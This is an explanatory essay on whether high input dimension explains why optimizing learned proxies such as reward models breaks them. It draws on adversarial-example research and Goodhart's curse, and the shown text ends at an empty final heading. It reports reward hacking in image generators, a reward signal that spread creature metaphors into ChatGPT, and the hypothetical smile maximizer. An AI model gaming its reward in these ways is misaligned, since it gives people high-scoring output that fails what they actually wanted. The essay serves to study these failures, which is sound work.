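# Does the dimension of the input explain when optimizing a learned proxy breaks it?

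## Learned proxies and the conjecture about dimension

A learned proxy is a machine learning model that estimates how good something is when the real standard is too slow or expensive to apply. That standard, which is what the designers actually want, is called the true objective. Engineers fit the model to examples or human judgments, then use its scores to guide another system. The best-known learned proxies are reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that a person has to check carefully to decide how helpful a response is or whether a claim is accurate, so the company trains a model to predict human preferences and optimizes the predictions instead.

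Optimizing against a learned proxy often improves the product, but it can also lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality people care about stalls or falls. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in every setting it examined, with image generators producing unrealistic artifacts that still scored high. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case that reached ChatGPT users. It traces the models' frequent use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to favor answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. Training amplified the habit, which then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality.

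Learned proxies may break under optimization because their inputs have many dimensions. An image classifier takes in thousands of numbers, and changing all of them by imperceptible amounts can make its answer badly wrong. Reward models also take in large inputs, so perhaps they break in the same way.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it hard to grade responses consistently but fairly easy to say which of two is better, so reward models usually learn from pairs. Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback. The request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, human or AI, picks the first, and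 the pair becomes one training example with that choice as its label. Datasets hold many thousands of these examples. *RRC* (2026), which studies open-ended tasks where no fixed rule can check an answer, trains its reward models on 40,500.

The model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer on top. The layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, the reward r. To connect that number to the annotators' choices, engineers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

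P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly changes its weights much more.

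Only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change its output. The loss covers only the responses in the dataset, so the score for a response unlike any of them is whatever the fitted weights happen to produce, and no annotator has checked it. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

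### Three ways to optimize against the score

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses, scores them all and keeps the top one. OpenAI found that even n = 4 significantly increased human preference for WebGPT, an early system that browsed the web to answer questions. With n = 64, the method beat a version of WebGPT trained by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but engineers can also fine-tune the model on the winning responses. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and says it typically uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

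In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Selecting outputs that the starting model produces once in 150 tries corresponds to roughly 5 nats.

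The same measure works for best-of-n, where the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 3.2 nats for n = 64 and grows very slowly with n. In summarization and similar tasks, OpenAI typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

The third method is to follow the gradient. A neural network's score is a differentiable function of its input, so developers can calculate which small change to the input numbers raises the score fastest, make that change, and repeat. This suits images, whose pixel values can move by small amounts. Developers also pass the gradient back into an image generator and update its weights. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a case in which this training raised the score from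 HPS v2.1, a model of human preferences about images, while other metrics and the visible quality of the pictures got worse. Flattening the reward model, so that small changes to its input or weights affected the score less, improved all the metrics together. This suggests that some of the false reward came from narrow peaks in the score.

Gradients also produce the best-known failures of image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by a stated measure of size, so that a model misjudges it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each input number of a panda photograph by 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. They chose the direction of each change from the gradient of the classifier's error. The two photographs look identical to a person, but the network labeled the original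 a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the picture with these figures.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's curse

Selection alone can make estimates misleading, even without an attacker or a neural network. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if a decision maker takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

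That disappointment is harmless because all three options were equally good, but unequal errors are more dangerous. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the bad five averages about $96 and beats every estimate for the good five about nine times in ten. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls estimates toward a prior expectation, with the strongest pull on the noisiest ones. Arbital objects that the correction assumes an accurate prior and accurate error estimates, and that a wide enough search will find the flaws in those too.

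Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He claims that optimizing a proxy U for the true value V selects for points where U exceeds V. The optimizer looks for very large values of U, and these are unusually likely to contain a large upward error. According to Arbital, the problem should grow as AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful system searches a larger space and finds smaller loopholes.

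### Two normal variables and a smile maximizer

The same page credits Scott Garrabrant with a puzzle for its thesis. Suppose U and V are normally distributed variables with a positive correlation, and only U is visible. No strategy for getting a high V then does better than selecting for high U. V will be less extreme than U, but it will probably still be very high.

Numbers make this concrete. Give both variables a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation be 0.8. Then V equals 0.8 × U plus an independent remainder with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the expected true value of any pick is 0.8 times its proxy score. For the largest of n normal draws, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the average as roughly (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Applying this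 to best-of-n selection on U gives:

| Candidates | Proxy score of the pick | True value of the pick | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

With 1,000 candidates, the selected candidate has a proxy score U of about 3.2 and a true value V of about 2.6. The chance that its true value is below that of an average candidate is well under one in ten thousand. Taken literally, Goodhart's curse holds in this example, because the search selects for U exceeding V and the gap widens as the number of candidates grows. But V also keeps rising, so the person selecting has no reason to stop.

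The smile maximizer, an imagined AI that learns to produce smiles as a proxy for human happiness, differs from the two normal variables because its proxy U has a separate peak where true value is near zero. With enough power, the AI fills the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which score extremely high on U but contain almost no happiness. Arbital points out that optimizing for real happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the number physically possible. So U is above average where true value peaks, but far below its own maximum.

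The page offers this only as a hint, and says that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from that remark. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the kind of answer that emerged, which doesn't mention dimension: the outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values.

### Mindermann's answer and its premises

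The AI researcher Sören Mindermann, writing as Sören Mind, gave an earlier answer in a 2017 comment, which he posted on the Arbital page and under Garrabrant's *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*. He suggested that the curse arises mostly when V depends on high-level features of the state of the world, in the way a neural network's output depends on its input. If the AI's estimate of those features is also a neural network, the AI can adjust the state until the estimated features are as large as possible. He wrote that this is the standard problem of adversarial examples, and that "one requirement there is that the input space is high-dimensional". The two normal variables cause no trouble because they don't depend on a flexible input that the AI could manipulate.

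Mindermann immediately qualified this. Noise can produce the winner's curse (the auction version of the optimizer's curse) without any flexible input, provided there are many data points. If the feature one cares about has a ceiling in the real world but the measurement noise has none, then among enough candidates, the ones that look best will be those with the most noise in their favor. He also described a version with no measurement noise, which is closer to a reward model that always gives the same response the same score. Picking the best of n data points is then a crude evolutionary search of the input space, maximizing the same score that an adversarial attack would maximize using the gradient.

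The comment is only a few paragraphs long and does not set out its argument in steps. Written out, the conjecture needs four premises:

1. The proxy reads a high-dimensional input.
2. A proxy of that kind gives some inputs far too high a score.
3. Optimization finds those inputs.
4. Those inputs are bad by the true objective.

The conjecture also implies that proxies with few inputs are safe to optimize, because it says that a proxy breaks only when its input has high dimension. This would make the conjecture useful to a designer, who could protect a proxy by giving it fewer inputs.

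Each premise of the conjecture has to be judged separately, because evidence for one may not support the others. The second premise is the one that depends on dimension. A rival account could accept that reward models make large errors but attribute them to something else, such as sparse training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. That can happen whatever the dimension of the input, although more dimensions presumably leave more of the input space without data.

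Whether the third premise holds depends on the search method. Goodfellow and his co-authors used the gradient to guide their search. Best-of-64 only chooses among 64 ordinary samples, so it is very unlikely to encounter an error that occurs once in a trillion samples.

The fourth requirement for a disaster like the smile maximizer's is that the search ends at something that is itself bad. A proxy can make an error without meeting this requirement. The altered photograph of the panda is still a good photograph of a panda, and a tiny edit that inflates the score of a helpful response leaves the response helpful. Nobody has received anything worse in either case.

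Arbital's example of ten actions counts against the broadest form of the converse. The actions are ten items on a list, with no high-dimensional input, yet picking the one with the highest estimate loses money about nine times in ten.

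## What dimension means here

The conjecture's first premise is that the proxy takes a high-dimensional input, but "dimension" can refer to at least five quantities. These can differ by a factor of a hundred or more for a single model, and the arguments about adversarial examples don't all rely on the same one.

Ambient dimension is how many numbers describe an input. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Classifiers usually take photographs from the larger ImageNet collection as crops of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

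Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to specify a point within the data that actually occur. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 598 pictures of a face, each with 4,096 brightness values. The pictures differ in pose and lighting, so a few numbers should be enough to specify any of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 photographs of cats or trucks at between 10 and 23, depending on the class and the method.

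Free directions are directions in input space along which the training data do not vary. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training image. A linear classifier could put any weight on that pixel and fit the data equally well, so its response to a bright corner depends on the weight's initial value. Subtracting the intrinsic dimension from the ambient dimension gives a rough count of free directions, about 3,050 for a class of CIFAR-10 images. The count is rough because real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so someone has to decide how little variation to treat as none.

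The optimizer may control only part of the input. A developer who optimizes an image by gradient can change every pixel value, while an attacker on a system with 500 sensor readings might have access to only 50. Best-of-64 sampling lets the optimizer choose among only 64 responses, which is 6 bits of choice however long the responses are.

Output dimension is the number of independent quantities a model returns. A reward model returns one number, while a language model writing 100 tokens (word fragments) can produce an enormous number of different sequences.

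| Sense of dimension | For a CIFAR-10 classifier | Argument that needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambient dimension | 3,072 | Many tiny changes add up to a large one; nearly every input lies close to an error |
| Intrinsic dimension | about 10 to 23 per class | Real images may not meet the assumptions behind such proofs |
| Free directions | about 3,050 | Training does not fix the model's response away from the data |
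| Dimensions the optimizer can change | up to 3,072 | A search can only exploit errors that it can reach |
| Output dimension | a choice among 10 classes | Models with small outputs are easier to control |

### Two estimates of the dimension of data

The participation ratio starts from the covariance matrix of the data, whose eigenvalues λ give the variance along perpendicular directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

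With eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2, the participation ratio is 36/12 = 3. With 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2, and with 6, 0 and 0 it is 1. It therefore counts directions but gives less weight to those with little variance. It can overstate the dimension of curved data. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2, even though one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point.

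Small samples make the participation ratio too low. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, 1/estimate is about 1/samples + 1/features + 1/true value, where the features are the measured quantities, drawn at random from a larger population. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 features, a true value of 1,000 gives an estimate of about 333, while a true value of 20 gives about 19. Low estimates are therefore fairly reliable, but high ones are probably too low.

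The two-nearest-neighbor method of Facco and colleagues estimates intrinsic dimension and works better on curved data. For each data point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbor by the distance to the nearest. If the points are evenly spread over that small neighborhood, the chance that this ratio exceeds m is m⁻ᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension. The second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter of the points on a flat sheet, and about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The method sorts the observed ratios, discards the largest 10% because outliers distort the fit, and finds the d that best fits the rest. For 2,500 points on a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, it estimated a dimension of 2.01.

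Even spread is only plausible when neighbors are close together, and the number of points this takes grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten points along each side of a cube needs 1,000 points in three dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred. With far fewer points, the nearest neighbors are so far apart that the edges of the data distort the ratios. Salvatore and colleagues explain that this pushes the estimate down, so they treat it as a lower bound when the true dimension is high. (They also apply both estimators to perceptual manifolds, the sets of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, and get far larger numbers than for real photographs.)

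The lower bound is a rule of thumb for high dimensions and can fail elsewhere. Facco and colleagues found that their method overestimated the dimension of Gaussian data and of cubes with sharp edges. The estimate also depends on scale. When they added slight noise in 20 extra directions to a flat sheet, the estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points. It rose with more points because neighbors were then close enough for the noise to matter.

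### Why text has no agreed dimension

A text of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 holds up to about 35,000 bits, since choosing each token takes about 17 bits. A CIFAR-10 picture with 8 bits per color value holds about 25,000. The two are similar in size by this count, but text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by another token, and swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Arguments about small changes depend on a measure of distance, and for text someone has to choose that measure.

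We could also count one dimension per token, which gives the text 2,048 dimensions, or count the numbers that a language model uses to represent it. Llama models represent each token with 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter version and 16,384 in the 405-billion-parameter version (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*). The same text would then have about 4 million dimensions for the smaller model and 34 million for the larger one, though someone who can only choose tokens reaches a tiny, finite part of either space.

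Even the figure in bits is too high for ordinary writing, much of which is predictable. Kuratov and colleagues searched for single input vectors from which a language model would reproduce a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B they managed up to 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words. The limit depended on how unpredictable the whole text was to the model, and length mattered only because longer text adds to that unpredictability. If dimension means information, a page of English has a lower dimension than a page of random words, and the exact value depends on the model used to predict the text.

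For a long response, all these counts except perhaps the last are in the thousands or higher, so the first premise is easy to accept for text. A claim that vulnerability grows with, say, the square root of dimension is much harder to apply, because the choice of count can change the prediction by a factor of a hundred.

### When the optimizer controls only part of the input

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) held the input size fixed and varied how much of the input an attacker could change. They used classifiers for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 10,000 validation images for ImageNet. For each image they drew a new random subspace, usually a random subset of the pixel values, and ran a gradient attack confined to it. They repeated this for a range of subspace sizes and budgets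 ε, where ε is the largest change allowed.

The attacker's success rate turned out to depend on a single combination of the two:

ε × (k/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here n is the ambient dimension, k is the number of dimensions the attacker can change, and p sets how the size of the change is measured. If the budget ε limits the largest change to any one pixel value (p = ∞), q is 1 and success depends on ε times k/n. If it limits the Euclidean length of the change (p = 2), success depends on ε times the square root of k/n. An attacker who can change only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs 100 times the budget of one who can change them all in the first case, and 10 times in the second.

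The same formula follows from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. When every pixel value may change by up to ε, each one can shift the total by ε times the size of its weight. A random 1% of the pixel values holds on average 1% of the total weight, so an attacker limited to those values needs 100 times the budget for the same shift. Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. The law fits less well when the budget limits the sum of all the changes (p = 1). An attacker of a linear classifier would then change only the number with the largest weight, so the shift depends on whether the subspace happens to include a number with a large weight.

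In practice, success fell substantially only when the share dropped below about 10%, or some 15,000 numbers for ImageNet. A designer who prevents the optimizer from changing half of the input should expect little protection, because the attacker needs at most twice the budget. Fixing 99.9% of the input would be a serious obstacle. But these subspaces were random, and an attacker who can choose the most useful directions will probably do better than the law predicts.

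The classifiers in this experiment still read the whole image, so the direct evidence is about what the optimizer can change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested ambient dimension in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which kept the content the same. Across a variety of networks, the distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space or the architecture of the networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), an earlier comparison on three sets of small images, found the same general trend, except that robustness also got worse for very small images under all but one of the attacks.

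### The ratio of input to output

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) proposed that vulnerability to adversarial attack depends on the ratio between the dimension of the input an attacker controls and the dimension of the output. An image classifier has thousands of input dimensions and few classes, so regions belonging to different classes can border each other almost everywhere. If the output had more dimensions than the input, most classes could not be close to any given point.

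Language models made it possible to vary both sides. They turn each input token into a vector of numbers, called activations, and Fort measured how many output tokens an attacker could dictate exactly by changing some of these vectors. The maximum grew linearly:

t_max = κ × a,

where a is the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker controls and κ is a constant for each model. In the open Pythia family, κ was about 24 for a model with 512 numbers per vector and about 128 for one with 2,048. Across the family, dictating one output token took roughly 16 to 25 input dimensions. Fort treats a token as one output dimension because choosing it takes about 16 bits, the same as storing one number in the vector. The constant was less stable outside Pythia, at 26 to 48 for three other models.

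An attacker who could only replace tokens was much weaker and needed about 8 input tokens for each output token. Measured in bits, however, the two attacks were within a factor of three. The token attack needed about 8 input bits per output bit, and the activation attack needed about 22. Fort counts this as evidence that the dimension of the controlled input explains most of the difference.

Kuratov and colleagues later also measured how much text one input vector can determine, and again found that capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. For random words, Pythia-1.4B could reproduce 139 tokens from a vector of 2,048 numbers, or about 15 dimensions per token, close to Fort's figure of 16 for that model. But Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 316 tokens from a vector of the same size, or 6.5 dimensions per token. The linear law therefore holds up fairly well, but the constant depends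 on the model and probably on how well it was trained. Fort has since argued, in the paper with Salvatore and Ganguli, that the critical quantity is the dimension of the perceptual manifold.

A reward model would be an extreme case for the ratio hypothesis. It can read 35,000 bits of text and return one number. If that number takes 16 bits to store, there are about 2,000 input bits for each output bit, compared with the 8 that sufficed in the token attack. This is an extrapolation, because Fort tested no reward model or any other model that outputs a single number. Fort also placed no limit on the size of the changes, so the results do not show that small changes would be enough.

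Experiments with small numbers of classes point the other way. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) merged CIFAR-10 classes to train networks with 2 to 10 outputs, then tested them all on telling one class from the rest. Going from 10 outputs to 6 made little difference, but networks with 4 or 2 were significantly more robust. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same trend on MNIST. In a theorem from *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), errors also become easier to find as the number of classes grows.

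These results may be compatible with Fort's. Cutting ten classes to two only reduces the output from 3.3 bits to 1, which hardly matters next to thousands of inputs, and it leaves an attacker one wrong answer to aim for instead of nine. Fort's attacker had to produce one particular output, which is closer to what an optimizer must do to raise a score. For images, at least, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a chosen class took only modestly more distortion than causing any error, and that the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

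A bigger problem for the extrapolation is that someone can control an output without exploiting an error. A teacher who grades essays out of ten also turns thousands of words into one number, and students can raise that number by writing better essays. The true objective has the same high ratio of input to output dimensions as the reward model, so a designer can't tell from the ratio alone whether a higher score comes from a better response or from a mistake in the reward model.

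## How small changes add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, an explanation that a weighted sum is enough to illustrate. At the time, most people suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear classifier picks a class from the sign of its weighted sum. Suppose an attacker wants to lower this score and may move each input by at most e. The best plan is to lower every input with a positive weight by e and raise every input with a negative weight by e. The score then falls by

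e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the absolute weights average a, the fall is e × a × n. The limit on each input stays at e however many inputs there are, but the total shift grows with n. Random changes have a much smaller effect because they mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size and each input moves up or down by e at random, the total shift is typically about e × a × √n. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker's shift is therefore about 100 times larger than a typical random one, which is why a classifier can tolerate camera noise and still fail under attack.

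Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the original digits wrong. When they made every pixel lighter or darker, whichever made an error more likely, by a quarter of the range from black to white, it got 99% wrong. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

This argument overlooks that the score the attacker has to overcome may grow with n too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if typical weights and pixel values stay the same, the score and the shift grow in proportion. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about 50 times as many inputs, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the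 digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

### When each input carries less signal

A small example shows when dimension does matter. There are two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Each of the n inputs equals the label times m, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so m is the signal in each input. The inputs are equally informative, so the best classifier weights them equally and its score is their sum.

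For an example labeled +1, the sum averages n × m. Its standard deviation is √n, because the variances of independent noise add up. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability Φ(m√n), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. An attacker who lowers every input by e lowers the sum by n × e. A typical example starts with a sum of n × m, so the classifier's answer flips when e reaches m. Accuracy under this attack is Φ((m − e)√n).

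With 100 inputs and a signal of 0.2 per input, the typical score is 20, the standard deviation is 10, and accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. With 10,000 inputs, a signal of 0.02 gives the same accuracy, since the typical score is 200 and the standard deviation is 100. But a change of 0.02 per input is enough to flip a typical example, a tenth of the change needed with 100 inputs. If the 10,000 inputs each carry the original signal of 0.2, the typical score is 2,000, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

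| Inputs | Signal per input | Accuracy | Change per input that flips a typical example | Accuracy when every input moves by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 0.2 | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 97.7% | 0.02 | almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | almost 100% | 0.2 | almost 100% |

So adding dimensions hurts here only when each input carries less signal. Extra inputs that are as informative as the old ones don't reduce robustness, and they help a lot against a change of 0.1. Cutting the last classifier in the table from 10,000 inputs to 100 would make it worse on both measures, which counts against the idea that a proxy becomes safer when it has fewer inputs.

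When the signal is thin, better training can't fix the problem. Equal weights are already the best choice, and 97.7% accuracy is only possible by adding up thousands of faint cues, which an attacker can reverse with equally faint changes. (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a related model, with one reliable input beside many weak ones, to study what robustness costs in accuracy.)

The result also depends on how one measures the attack. The flipping change has Euclidean length m√n, which is 2 in both of the 97.7% cases, while the input's length grows from about 10 to about 100. So the attack gets smaller per coordinate and relative to the whole input, but not in absolute length.

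In real images, neighboring pixels resemble each other. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that nearly copy the old ones, so the signal per pixel and most of the variation between digits stay the same. This fits Tanay and Griffin's result. They also built two classes of 10,000-pixel images with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could reach its boundary only by turning the right half gray, which people also see as midway between the classes.

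The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls high dimension only a potential cause of adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, a small change to the input is enough to change the predicted label when the score is small compared with the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The new prediction is a mistake only if the true label stays the same.

### Random starting weights

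Neural networks are more vulnerable to small changes in enlarged images than Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier was. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the networks' initial weights.

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly linear, with its gradient as the weights. An attacker who can change each input by e can therefore raise the network's loss (its measure of error) by about e times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This approximation worked well on CIFAR-10, where the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, across different training methods.

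Engineers usually give a neuron with n inputs random starting weights with a variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the absolute values of all n weights add up to about √n. Goodfellow and his co-authors had predicted growth in proportion to n, without accounting for typical weights shrinking as inputs are added. The growth would disappear only if the weights shrank faster, to about 1/n, as in an ordinary average.

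Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root law at initialization for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional networks, with almost no dependence on the architecture. Their theorem doesn't cover residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result for convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. A single gradient step about 1/√n as long as the input usually flips the output. For an ImageNet crop, this would be about 0.26% of the input's length, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. But the result concerns untrained networks, whose answers are arbitrary.

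To see how input size affects trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. The copies added no information, and accuracy was the same at every size. After ordinary training, the gradient sum still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. From 32 to 256 pixels a side, the number of inputs, n, rises 64-fold, so the law predicts an eightfold increase in the gradient sum.

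The thin-signal example can't explain this, because copying a pixel doesn't dilute its signal. The difference from Tanay and Griffin's experiment probably comes from training. Their linear classifier ends up with essentially the same weights wherever training starts, but a neural network's final weights can depend partly on its initial ones.

Training on adversarial examples, which reduces the gradients, made vulnerability depend less on image size. Mild versions did this with almost no loss of accuracy. Strong enough training removed the dependence, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point. For a given accuracy, networks for all four image sizes were then about equally vulnerable, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32.

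The comparison changed when the larger images contained real detail. The same team made a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels and compared these with shrunken copies. Networks trained on adversarial examples achieved a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the copies. So extra input dimensions can also help a network if they carry real information and the network is trained for robustness.

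As training went on in these experiments, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger inputs. This may be where the remaining fragility comes from. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect that away from the training images, networks drift back toward the gradients they had at the start of training.

### Slopes that training never touches

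Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that part of a network can remain unchanged throughout training. Their network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's score is a fixed combination of these outputs, so training changes only the weights inside the neurons.

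The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to its weights is the input. Each training step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to a neuron's weights. If a corner pixel is always black (zero), every step adds zero to its weight. The weights also stay the same in any direction perpendicular to all the training data. If the data lie in a subspace, the updates lie in it too, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

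On ordinary inputs this leftover part has no effect, because it multiplies zero. An attacker can step out of the subspace, and then it matters. The neurons' random leftovers combine into a slope, and Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability, its steepness at any point in the subspace is at least

√(½ × share of neurons active × share of directions that are free).

With half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.50 if 99% of directions are free, 0.35 if half are free and 0.05 if 1% are free. The input's dimension doesn't change the bound if the fraction of free directions stays the same, so an image with 3,072 numbers can have the same bound as one with 150,528.

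Ambient dimension matters again when the attack is compared with the size of the input. An input of n numbers, each with a typical size of 1, has a length of about √n. The scores of the least certain training examples hardly grow with n, because training nearly stops once the network gets them confidently right. If the slope is also constant, a change of roughly constant length can change the network's answer on such an example, and that length is a shrinking fraction of the input's length as n grows.

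A large slope at one point doesn't guarantee a flip, since the slope could flatten a little farther on. A second theorem constructs a single direction that flips the network's answer for any input in the subspace, with a shorter step when the network is less certain. This theorem is much more restrictive because it requires several hundred times as many free directions as hidden neurons, which allows about eight neurons for a CIFAR-10 image and about 200 for an ImageNet crop.

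Melamed and colleagues also proved that two changes to training reduce the slope:

- **Smaller starting weights.** Cutting the standard deviation from 1/√n to 1/(n√2) makes the slope at most 1/√n. An attack that relies on this slope then has to be about as large as the input. For 3,072 inputs, the starting weights have to be 78 times smaller than usual.
- **Weight decay.** This common technique shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The data never push the free part back up, so it fades exponentially. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, it halves about every 14,000 steps and takes about 87,000 steps to shrink 78-fold.

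Both remedies work only in the free directions. In an experiment with handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network harder to attack overall, but hardly changed its resistance to attacks that stayed within the data subspace. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also note that very small starting weights make deep networks impossible to train, because the signal dies out on its way through the layers.

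The theorem also requires directions in which the data don't vary at all, and real photographs may have none. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 numbers per image, so slight noise is probably enough to make the images vary in every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so training does change the weights there, though presumably slowly. Convolutional networks complicate this further because their first layer applies the same small filters all over the image. A filter that reads a 3 × 3 patch has just 27 inputs, and all of them vary.

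### Do large trained networks keep these slopes?

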